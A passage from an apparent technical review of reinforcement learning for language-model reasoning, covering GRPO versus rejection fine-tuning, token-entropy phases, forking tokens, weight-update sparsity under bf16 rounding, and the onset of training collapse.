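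This explanation is incomplete, because Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT moves the weights in the same direction as policy gradient. In the example, the spurious step appears in three quarters of all rollouts but only half of the successful ones, so imitating successes would on average make it rarer too. The researchers attribute the later gap between the two methods to small samples and repeated imitation.

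The two methods also weight problems differently. In GRPO with groups of four, the positive advantages add up to the same total whether one rollout succeeds or three do. RFT gives three successes three times the total weight of one, and it keeps training on problems that the model always solves. This difference in weighting could also explain why RFT falls behind on hard problems, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

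### What pretraining has to provide

The researchers also varied how often contractions appeared in pretraining. When a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the data generator picks the contraction a quarter of the time if all four have equal weight. With a contraction weight of 4, as in the main experiments, it picks the contraction four times in seven. A higher weight also makes contractions more likely to follow one another.

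Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions during GRPO, while higher weights led to earlier and more frequent ones. To separate the effect of frequency from that of order, the team prepared data that had about as many contractions as the data at weight 2, but with fewer of them in succession. A model pretrained on these data behaved much like one pretrained at weight 1, so practice with sequences of contractions mattered more than the total number of contractions. This supports the view that GRPO compresses procedures the model has already practiced step by step.

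### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

To see whether a pretrained language model would also learn shortcuts, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate does and how to eliminate one gate at a time. They then trained it using GRPO, with a reward for only the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

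The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but it rarely solved larger ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Every step in these solutions was valid, and each solution had at least one step that eliminated several gates. The comparison covers only the start and end of GRPO, so it can't show whether the change was sudden.

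The table lists the shortcuts the researchers examined. The symbol ⊕ means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so Y ⊕ Y is always false. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

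The fine-tuning data contained none of these shortcuts, and the variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorized fixed strings. The model also used the third shortcut, which removes a constant in the same way as the first two, although training never required it. It never used the fourth, absorption, which works differently. Absorption is a standard law of logic that Qwen3-4B almost certainly saw in pretraining. If GRPO had only revived laws learned in pretraining, absorption might have appeared too, so its absence makes recombination the more likely explanation.

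## Token entropy and successive phases within a run

In the rewrite grammar, researchers could check every step and see when shortcuts replaced single rules. They can't do this with ordinary mathematics, so several groups instead log token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, and divide a training run into phases at the points where the entropy curve bends. This measure differs from the entropy ratio that Zhu and colleagues linked to first successes, which compares parts of a single failed response. The meaning of the phases depends on which tokens go into the average.

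### A fast fall and a slow one

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families on mathematics and programming. They used neither a KL penalty nor a bonus for high entropy. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then declined slowly toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then leveled off. The table shows averages over the 11 models for runs of 2,400 updates.

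| Updates completed | Share of the total entropy loss | Share of the total accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73% | 76% |
| 800 | 94% | Over 93% |

Entropy fell quickly at first, then more slowly than a constant proportional rate would predict. At a constant rate, a loss of 73 percent in the first 200 updates would have reached 99.5 percent by update 800. The slowdown could come from two successive processes within each run, or from averaging 11 runs that each decline at a different rate.

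*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen et al., 2025) splits a GRPO run at the bend into a "rising stage" and a "plateau stage". In the rising stage, entropy fell mainly in wrong answers. Garbled text, mixed languages and badly formatted answers became rarer, so some of the early gain probably came from cleaner output, as it did in several open replications. In the plateau stage, more than 99 percent of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. The larger changes were mostly at positions where the next token was uncertain.

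### A formula for accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula relates the two curves:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the average token entropy on training problems, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to each model and dataset. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, for example, accuracy is 25 percent at an entropy of 0.6, about 40 percent at 0.3, 47 percent at 0.1 and 50 percent at zero. The accuracy at zero entropy, b − a, is the ceiling because entropy cannot fall any further.

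The formula fits each curve of more than 200 data points with two coefficients. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, and the coefficients changed smoothly with model size. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning trades entropy for accuracy at a rate set by the model and the data.

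The prediction is less impressive than it sounds. The first 36 steps are about 15 percent of the run, but if these runs followed the average pattern, more than three quarters of the gain had probably occurred by then. The formula can also predict accuracy at a later step only if the entropy at that step is known. Many smooth functions can relate two curves that both change quickly and then flatten. In the example above, a straight line stays within half a point of the formula at every entropy below 0.3. The fit is therefore weak evidence that losing entropy causes accuracy to rise.

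Cui and colleagues tested accuracy every four rollout steps and report that a curve relating accuracy to entropy fit closely throughout. If a model had switched to a much better method without a matching change in entropy, its accuracy would have risen abruptly above that curve. Large jumps in average accuracy at constant entropy are therefore unlikely in these runs, although accuracy on individual problems could still have jumped.

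### Why entropy usually falls

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, which is an entropy of 0.33. If training raises the likely token to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If it raises the rare token to 0.15, entropy rises to 0.42. Cui and colleagues derive the general rule for basic policy gradient:

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π·A),

where η is the learning rate, π is the probability of each possible token and A is its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that earn a high advantage are mostly ones the model already favors. The derivation assumes that every token in every context has its own adjustable parameter, which isn't true of a real network. But in a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance and the measured loss of entropy followed similar curves.

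The covariance was higher on easy problems than on hard ones, so the early fall in entropy comes largely from answers the model already gave often. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) also found that the model consistently assigned higher probability to responses with a positive advantage than to those with a negative one. Both findings are consistent with RL amplifying responses the model already favored.

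The rule also suggests that entropy on a hard problem could rise briefly when the model's success rate on it jumps. If a model starts out giving one wrong answer 99 percent of the time and the right answer 1 percent, then as it learns the right answer, entropy over the two must rise until they are equally common, and only then fall. An average over thousands of problems would hide this brief rise.

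### Moving the ceiling

Cui and colleagues warn that their formula may not be universal, and they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Results from their remedy, KL-Cov, support this. The method applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's page for users of the training library verl, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as under GRPO once the GRPO run had leveled off. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. With fixed coefficients, the formula predicts lower accuracy at higher entropy, so these results imply that the coefficients depend on the update method as well as on the model and data.

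Ordinary clipping settings can change the entropy curve too. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), GRPO with a high upper clip limit first lost entropy and then regained it. With the lower limit set to ε = 0.1, entropy rose throughout, while at 0.2 or more it fell rapidly toward zero. Accuracy was lower at both extremes. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes part of the usual decline to clipping and concludes that RLVR does not inherently reduce exploration. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) explains that a higher upper limit keeps entropy-raising updates that ordinary clipping would block.

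Entropy can also change without any useful signal in the reward. Chen, Li and colleagues found that under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and that validation accuracy could improve while entropy rose. A phase defined by falling entropy may therefore start or end because of a training setting such as clipping. Falling entropy can also have a downside that accuracy doesn't measure. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) links larger drops in entropy to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

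### Execution first, planning later

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that in the first phase a model becomes reliable at low-level work such as arithmetic and substitution, and in the second it improves mainly by exploring high-level plans. On their account, "aha moments" occur when the model discovers and adopts a new strategy.

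To test the idea, they separate planning tokens from execution tokens in four steps:

1. They collect phrases of three to five words from correct solutions.
2. A language model converts each phrase into a numerical representation, and an algorithm groups phrases with similar meanings.
3. They count how many solutions contain a phrase from each group and keep the top 20 percent of groups.
4. Tokens inside the remaining phrases count as planning, and all other tokens count as execution.

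"Let's try a different angle" is a planning phrase, for example, whereas a calculation is execution.

Early in training, the perplexity of execution tokens (which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability) dropped sharply and then flattened. Their entropy also fell in many runs. To track planning, Wang, Xu and colleagues computed "semantic entropy", which is high when a model uses many different planning phrases about equally often. Four equally common phrases give 1.39, but if one accounts for 70 percent of uses and the others for 10 percent each, the figure is 0.94. In the Qwen runs, semantic entropy rose steadily, along with accuracy and response length. The variety of execution steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about the same.

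The phases differed between models:

| Model | Early consolidation of execution | Diversity of planning phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B base models | Clear | Rises steadily |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two image models | Brief or absent | Rises from the start |
| Llama-3.1-8B base model | Long | No lasting growth; accuracy stagnates, then falls |
| Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Absent | Rises from the start |

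The two Llama models share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from what they learned before reinforcement learning. The distilled model had already learned from long reasoning traces. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the base model settled on simple reasoning patterns while mastering execution, and then had too little variety left to explore. But it may simply have had few useful plans to begin with, as Gandhi and colleagues found for Llama on Countdown.

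The paper calls the phases overlapping because planning phrases can become more varied while the entropy of execution tokens is still falling. It marks the phases on charts but gives no rule for finding the step at which one ends. None of the curves it describes has a sharp boundary, and they show at most a shift in the balance between two gradual changes.

Some of the evidence fits the account poorly. GPT-4o sorted the errors in failed responses into planning errors and others, and planning errors declined more in every model. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the other errors did not decline at all, although the first phase should improve execution. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that better execution didn't help because the plans were still wrong. Another possible explanation is that the model became more confident in its calculations but not more accurate, since perplexity measures only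 confidence.

The growth in diversity could also have other causes. Longer responses have more room for different phrases, so a fair test would compare excerpts of equal length. In all the experiments, the researchers also raised the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens once more than 20 percent of responses reached it. In runs where this happened, the higher limit could have contributed to the later growth in length and diversity, as it may have in R1-Zero.

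The team also tried to speed up the second phase with HICRA, which increases every planning token's advantage by 20 percent of its size. Averaged over six math benchmarks, the Qwen3-4B base model scored 48.7 percent with HICRA and 44.6 with GRPO, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 23.0 with HICRA and 22.5 with GRPO. Planning tokens in failed attempts also get the bonus, which shrinks their penalty. If a planning phrase appears in one success with an advantage of +1 and one failure with −1, GRPO's updates cancel, while HICRA gives the phrase 1.2 − 0.8 = +0.4. HICRA therefore promotes planning phrases even when they don't help, so their later spread is weak evidence that the phase occurs naturally. A control that gives the same bonus to equally common phrases of another kind would show whether the gains depend on planning.

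### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues introduced forking tokens, which they select by the model's uncertainty instead of by meaning. They first tested whether these tokens matter by changing the sampling temperature in Qwen3-8B. Raising it only at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it only at other tokens, where a higher temperature could produce nonsense.

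They then trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, updating on either all tokens or only the 20 percent with the highest entropy in each batch. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same rule to smaller Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on math benchmarks. The two studies used different benchmarks, so only the differences between all-token and high-entropy training are comparable across them.

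| Study and base model | All tokens | Top 20% only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | +0.5 |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | +3.0 |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | +4.1 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | −0.5 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | −0.7 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | +0.8 |

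The benefit seems to grow with model size, and below about 10 billion parameters it is close to zero. Wang, Yu and colleagues report that dropping the other tokens also stabilized training of the largest model, so part of the 4-point gain may reflect instability in the ordinary run. The models trained on forking tokens wrote longer responses at all three sizes, which could also have improved their scores.

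When the team instead trained Qwen3-8B on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, accuracy was far lower than in ordinary training. Training this model on the 10 or 50 percent of tokens with the highest entropy gave much the same result as training on the top 20 percent. On the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, using the top 10 percent was slightly worse than using 20 percent, and using all tokens was clearly worse. The team also tried Llama-3.1-8B, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 solutions from a Qwen model. Training on forking tokens again gave higher accuracy, but accuracy was so low in both versions that the team considers the result less convincing.

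The size of the updates explains part of the contrast. When a model writes a token with probability π, the update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − π. For a choice between two tokens with an entropy of 0.01, the likely token has a probability of about 0.999, so its update is about a thousandth of the maximum. About half of the positions in Qwen3-8B's responses have entropy this low or lower. The model therefore learns little from them in ordinary training, whatever role they play in the reasoning, and dropping them removes far less than half of the learning signal.

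A high-entropy token is not necessarily a decision about strategy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that self-verification and error correction tend to occur where entropy is high. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but that fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens belonged to phrases they classified as planning. Many of the others may only be choices of wording.

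### Rare tokens and credit

At an uncertain position, the model sometimes samples a very unlikely token. Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that such tokens can produce large, unstable updates, which seems to conflict with training on high-entropy positions. Lv and colleagues combine the two concerns in one measure:

RSI = 1 + log π / H,

where π is the probability of the sampled token and H is the entropy at its position. RSI is near 1 for predictable tokens and strongly negative for surprising ones. Their method drops tokens above an upper bound or below −6. At an entropy of 0.7, the lower bound excludes tokens with a probability under about 0.7 percent. At higher entropy, where unlikely tokens are more normal, the cutoff is lower.

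This raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.3 for the 3-billion one and 2.2 for the 7-billion one. Removing the lower bound eliminated the gain on the 3-billion-parameter model, so the rare tokens seem to matter. But the upper bound differed between the models, and with the other two bounds that Lv and colleagues tried, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.1 points. They report a single random seed, so much of the advantage could come from choosing the best of three settings.

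*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how much credit a token deserves for the outcome. It proves that the information a token carries about the reward can't exceed the token's entropy. If the model was almost certain to write "=" at a given position, seeing "=" there gives almost no information about whether the answer will be right. High entropy doesn't guarantee that a token is informative, since an uncertain choice between "so" and "thus" may carry no information about the reward. Entropy also doesn't show whether to encourage or discourage a token.

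To separate these effects, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B four times, using only high- or low-entropy tokens from either correct or wrong responses. Low-entropy tokens helped early but soon stopped. With correct responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many additional steps to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024 as training on high-entropy tokens. With wrong responses, training on high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast. These results support the idea that the tokens most useful for learning change during a run, though the researchers isolated each kind of token for a whole run and didn't observe the change within an ordinary one.

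Deng and colleagues found that replacing an uncertain token near the start of a response changed the final accuracy much more than replacing one near the end. Yet giving extra weight to late tokens during training improved accuracy more than giving it to early ones. The tokens that most influence an answer are therefore not always the best ones to train on.

### Phases in the data and phases in the categories

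The fast start and slow finish appear in the average over all tokens, before any sorting into classes. Claims about what the model learns in each phase are much less certain because they depend on those classes.

Wang, Xu and colleagues identify the later phase with planning. Deng and colleagues looked at the tokens whose probabilities changed most in the plateau stage and found the highest proportion among numbers and mathematical symbols (0.039), which Wang, Xu and colleagues would count as execution. The proportions were 0.034 for self-monitoring words such as "wait", 0.033 for general words and 0.031 for logical connectors. These differences are too small to clearly favor any class. The two studies also measure different things, so the variety of planning phrases can grow even if the largest probability changes occur in other tokens.

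The boundary between planning and execution is debatable. The published list of planning phrases includes "so", "but", "now" and "we can", which often just connect two calculations. Everything outside the list counts as execution, including formatting and most of the uncertain tokens that Wang, Yu and colleagues call forks. Wang, Xu and colleagues randomly removed 30 percent of the phrases and got nearly the same curves, so the list doesn't need to be complete, but a list of ordinary connecting phrases might pass the same test. The definition of forking tokens has a similar weakness, because a rule that always selects the most uncertain 20 percent of tokens will label some as forks in any model, however certain the model has become.

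A fairer test would look for breaks in the curves without using token classes, and check whether the breaks recur with other random seeds. Wang, Yu and colleagues published one series that shows what such a break might look like. They measured the overlap in high-entropy positions between the Qwen3-14B base model and its trained version, including values at intermediate checkpoints.

| Training step | High-entropy positions shared with the base model |
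|---|---|
| 112 | 98.70% |
| 160 | 93.04% |
| 480 | 93.02% |
| 800 | 93.03% |
| 864 | 87.45% |
| 1,360 | 86.67% |

Nearly all of the change falls into two short intervals, although the researchers call it gradual. Between steps 160 and 800, the overlap changed by only 0.02 points, which is surprisingly little for a model still in training. The two drops could be real transitions or the result of an error in saving or labeling the checkpoints. Checking accuracy and response length at the same checkpoints, and repeating the run with the same settings, would help distinguish these explanations.

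## Which weights change

If a model suddenly starts to write differently, as the two drops in the Qwen3-14B series might suggest, some of its weights must have changed first. Researchers can look for such changes by comparing saved checkpoints weight by weight, but most studies compare only the model before and after training. These studies find that reinforcement learning leaves many stored weights exactly as they were. Some researchers take this to mean that all the learning happens in a small part of the network.

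### Counting unchanged weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten released models with their starting points. They define update sparsity as

sparsity = 1 − (changed weights / all weights),

and count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights stayed the same, including 86.0 percent in R1-Zero. The authors summarize this as reinforcement learning updating 5 to 30 percent of the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Most of the ten models learned from preferences or from a learned reward model, so R1-Zero is one of the few that bear directly on RLVR.

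A fixed tolerance can miss real changes. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the gap between neighboring values grows with their size. Near 0.001 the gap is about 0.0000076, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Lowering the tolerance to 0.00000001 reduces the share of weights counted as unchanged from 80.8 to 52.5 percent in one PPO model, but only from 77.0 to 75.3 percent in a model trained with PRIME, an RLVR method that also rewards intermediate steps.

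*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead counts a weight as unchanged only if its 16-bit value is identical before and after training.

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Supervised, on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 2.8% |
| The resulting distilled model | GRPO on math | 53.8% |
| The same distilled model | Second ProRL run | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B base | Supervised, on math | 18.8% |
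| Qwen3-14B base | GRPO on math | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on math | 91.7% |

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning also holds under the stricter test. The two Qwen3-14B models perform similarly on math, so the difference between them doesn't simply reflect how much each learned. But ProRL, which trained for much longer, changed more than 60 percent of the weights, too many to count as a small subnetwork.

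### How a small update disappears

The bfloat16 values closest to 0.01 are 0.00995, 0.01001 and 0.01007. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step. A weight of 0.01001 then becomes 0.010013, which rounds back to 0.01001.

Most training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these updates add up. After 11 steps in the same direction, the 32-bit weight is closer to 0.01007, so the 16-bit weight changes. Without a 32-bit copy, the small updates are lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) found that fine-tuning robot-control models this way lost at least 96 percent of the updates at a learning rate of 0.00001.

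Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight updates in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters during GRPO on math problems. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the 16-bit values stayed the same. An unchanged weight therefore usually did receive a gradient, but its updates were too small to change its 16-bit value.

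### Why supervised fine-tuning changes more

Rounding affects supervised fine-tuning too, so it can't explain the contrast by itself. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model usually trains on text to which it already assigns high probability, because it generated that text itself. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, left less than 8 percent unchanged when the responses were unlike the model's own. A KL penalty made little difference. With it, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8 percent without it.

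Reinforcement learning usually needs smaller learning rates than supervised fine-tuning, which could instead explain the sparsity. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate in RLVR, most of the sparsity disappeared.

The two causes may also work together. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in supervised fine-tuning, the current gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the running average of earlier gradients, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In RLVR the similarity was −0.007. Updates that keep changing direction largely cancel. If the weight in the example moved up or down at random, it would need about 100 steps instead of 11 to reach the next 16-bit value. None of these studies varies the data source and the learning rate independently, so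 the contribution of each is unknown.

### Whether there is a special subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues found that a similar fraction of weights changed in nearly every matrix of the network. The normalization layers, which rescale the signal between other layers, hardly changed. Rounding may explain this, because their weights are often close to 1, and changing a 16-bit value near 1 takes an update roughly a hundred times larger than changing one near 0.01.

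The updates were also nearly full rank, meaning that they changed each matrix in almost as many independent directions as possible. In four models, the average rank was more than 99 percent of the maximum. An update can easily have full rank even if it changes few of the entries. For example, an update that changes only the 1,000 diagonal entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has full rank but changes just 0.1 percent of the entries.

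Different runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. Of the weights that one DPO run changed, 60.5 percent also changed in a second run with a different random seed, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. Even when the seed, data and algorithm all differed, PRIME changed 59.1 percent of the weights that DPO had changed, compared with 23.0 percent expected by chance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found similar agreement among five RLVR runs. Some of this overlap probably comes from rounding, because runs from the same model start with the same small weights, and small weights change most easily in 16-bit storage.

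Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed during full training, and recovered the accuracy of full training. With PRIME, the retrained model scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 percent after full training. With DPO, the average score was also slightly higher.

The researchers also conclude that the two models are nearly identical, but this is less convincing. With PRIME, 90.5 percent of the final weights matched, but that figure includes the frozen weights, which match almost by definition. If about 20 percent of the weights were free to change, as in the researchers' breakdown of a PRIME run, nearly half of those ended up different. All the weights matched within a looser tolerance of 0.0001. But at the learning rate in these runs, a weight would have to move in one direction for about 200 steps to change by that much,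 so many weights may also have been that close to their starting values.

Other subsets of weights also work fairly well. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for 320 steps while freezing different subsets of its weights. They chose these subsets before training, based on the weights' starting values. "Principal" weights are the largest in a low-rank approximation of each matrix.

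| Weights free to change | Average accuracy on four math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All | 57.4% |
| Principal half | 53.8% |
| Other half | 55.4% |
| Smallest 59 percent | 56.7% |
| Random 74 percent | 55.3% |

The choice of weights makes a difference of only a few points, so no single subnetwork seems essential. Choosing small weights worked best, and RLVR's visible changes are also concentrated in them.

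### A theory of where updates land

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates". First, each update can change the model's output probabilities only slightly. Second, the structure of the pretrained matrices steers updates away from the matrices' dominant directions. Third, 16-bit rounding hides the smallest changes. On this account, updates are already concentrated in certain weights, and rounding makes this look like sparsity.

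In their main test of the second gate, the researchers scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output. They permuted attention heads and rotated matrices in one layer, only rotated matrices in the other, and then applied RLVR. In both layers, the weights that changed overlapped only at chance level with those that changed in an unscrambled run, while the overlap stayed high elsewhere. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure guides the updates.

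But scrambling by permutation moves weights to new positions, so the same functional weights could change and still appear in different places. Scrambling by rotation mixes weights into new values, which changes which entries are small and therefore easy to alter in 16-bit storage. The result rules out a preference for fixed positions in the matrix, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model's structure from that of rounding.

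Comparing whole matrices gives better evidence for the second gate and doesn't depend on counting individual weights. RLVR barely changed the dominant directions or their strengths, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more.

### Higher precision and a simpler optimizer

If rounding hides most updates, more precise storage should reveal them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that sparsity largely disappears with 32-bit weights, according to both Zhu, Zhang and colleagues and Miahi and Belilovsky. Task performance did not improve. The sparsity remains if the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy but the model still runs on 16-bit weights. In that common set-up, Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 99.4 percent of the 16-bit weights stayed the same at each step.

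Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, kept the 16-bit format but rounded up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the result is correct on average. Between 2 and 15 percent of the 16-bit weights then changed per step, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 percent under ordinary rounding. Some of those changes are noise from the random rounding, but the experiment confirms that the number of weights that change depends heavily on how the software stores them.

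The optimizer also affects how many weights change. Because Adam rescales updates, weights with small gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. In *Do We Need Adam?*, SGD changed about 0.01 percent of the weights in Qwen3-8B, or roughly 800,000, while AdamW, a common version of Adam, changed 8.7 percent. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the SGD model averaged 70.0 percent on six benchmarks and the AdamW model averaged 69.5 percent.

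The average rank of the update was 88 percent of the maximum with AdamW but 26 percent with SGD, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce nearly full-rank updates either. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because an update can't have a higher rank than the number of entries it changes.

### Small weight changes and large behavioral ones

Both sparse and dense updates can happen slowly or within a few steps, so sparsity doesn't show whether a change was sudden. The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how much behavior changed. In *RL's Razor*, neither the sparsity nor the rank of an update reliably predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task was a much better predictor.

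Gao and Gao report that at step 99 of a programming run, the 16-bit model solved 59.8 percent of the test problems, while the 32-bit copy solved only 9.1 percent. The 16-bit model was made by rounding the 32-bit weights, so each weight differed by at most half the gap between adjacent 16-bit values. Tiny differences across many weights can evidently add up to a large change in behavior.

Rounding can also affect when a change appears. In another experiment, Gao and Gao tested Qwen3-1.7B on 64 knights-and-knaves puzzles. A single update raised the 32-bit model's accuracy from 17 to 84 percent, while the 16-bit model stayed at 19 percent for three updates. One small update can hardly have taught the model logic, so it probably made an existing ability more reliable or helped the model finish its answers.

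The delay also appeared in a full training run. After 19 steps, accuracy on new puzzles had risen from 12 percent to 22 percent with ordinary rounding and 79 percent with random rounding. Gao and Gao estimate that ordinary rounding leaves the model that writes the rollouts 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer. The number format can therefore cause part of a plateau, even if the later improvement is real. They tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, and several results rest on one seed. Precision can also contribute to failed runs (see the next section).

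### Following the weights through a run

Comparing R1-Zero's first and last weights can't show when its use of "wait" spiked, but a few studies of other models have tracked weights during training. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run. The share of weights that still matched the starting model declined gradually and leveled off at around 80 percent. On average, about 7 percent of the weights changed between consecutive checkpoints. Over the whole run, 72 percent never changed, 8 percent changed and then returned to their starting values, and 20 percent ended up different.

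Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints at steps 240, 720 and 1,200 of another run. The rows and columns with the most changes were already visible at step 240, and later changes filled in the same pattern. Miahi and Belilovsky compared the weights after each of 400 steps and found that fewer than 2 percent of the 16-bit values changed in even the most active steps. Each value changes in a jump, but different weights jump at different times, so the total changes smoothly.

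The weights changed gradually in these runs, but none of the runs was selected for an abrupt change in behavior. A better test would save the weights every few steps around a known jump, such as the one in DELTA after about 450 steps without improvement. Counting changed weights might still not reveal the jump, because Adam keeps step sizes similar whether gradients are large or small. Researchers would also need to check whether the updates began to point in a consistent new direction, and whether undoing only the updates made around the jump removed the new behavior.

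## Sudden collapse and misleading reward jumps

Rounding can delay an improvement, as in Gao and Gao's experiments, and can also contribute to a run's collapse. In some runs, the reward climbs for hundreds of steps and then falls within a few dozen. In others, the reward keeps climbing while the model gets worse at the intended task.

### What a collapse looks like

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems until its validation accuracy collapsed around step 300. Much earlier, near step 110, the average response had grown from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 within a few steps. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the proposed update, also rose during training. It should shrink as a model masters its training problems, so the researchers conclude that noise was replacing useful signal.

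A run can also fail much sooner. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on math problems, and one run with plain GRPO failed after 60 steps. Another run, which started from the base model, failed at step 105, and its token entropy fluctuated heavily instead of sinking toward zero. Watching only for falling entropy is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of failure.

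A high learning rate or a badly designed reward can cause a similar collapse. A collapse can also follow a sudden gain, as on DELTA's pattern-matching tasks. Much recent work studies a cause in the training software, and researchers can test this cause by removing it and checking whether the collapse disappears.

### Two probabilities for the same token

Most training systems use two programs. An inference engine, such as vLLM, writes the rollouts quickly, and a separate training engine computes the updates. Both load the same weights, yet they can give the same token different probabilities. The training–inference mismatch for one token is

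δ = log π_train − log π_rollout,

where π_train is the training engine's probability for the token and π_rollout is the inference engine's. If these are 0.45 and 0.50, δ is about −0.11. On average the difference is tiny, but in one run with Qwen3-1.7B, |δ| came close to 1 for some tokens, so one engine considered them about 2.7 times as likely as the other did.

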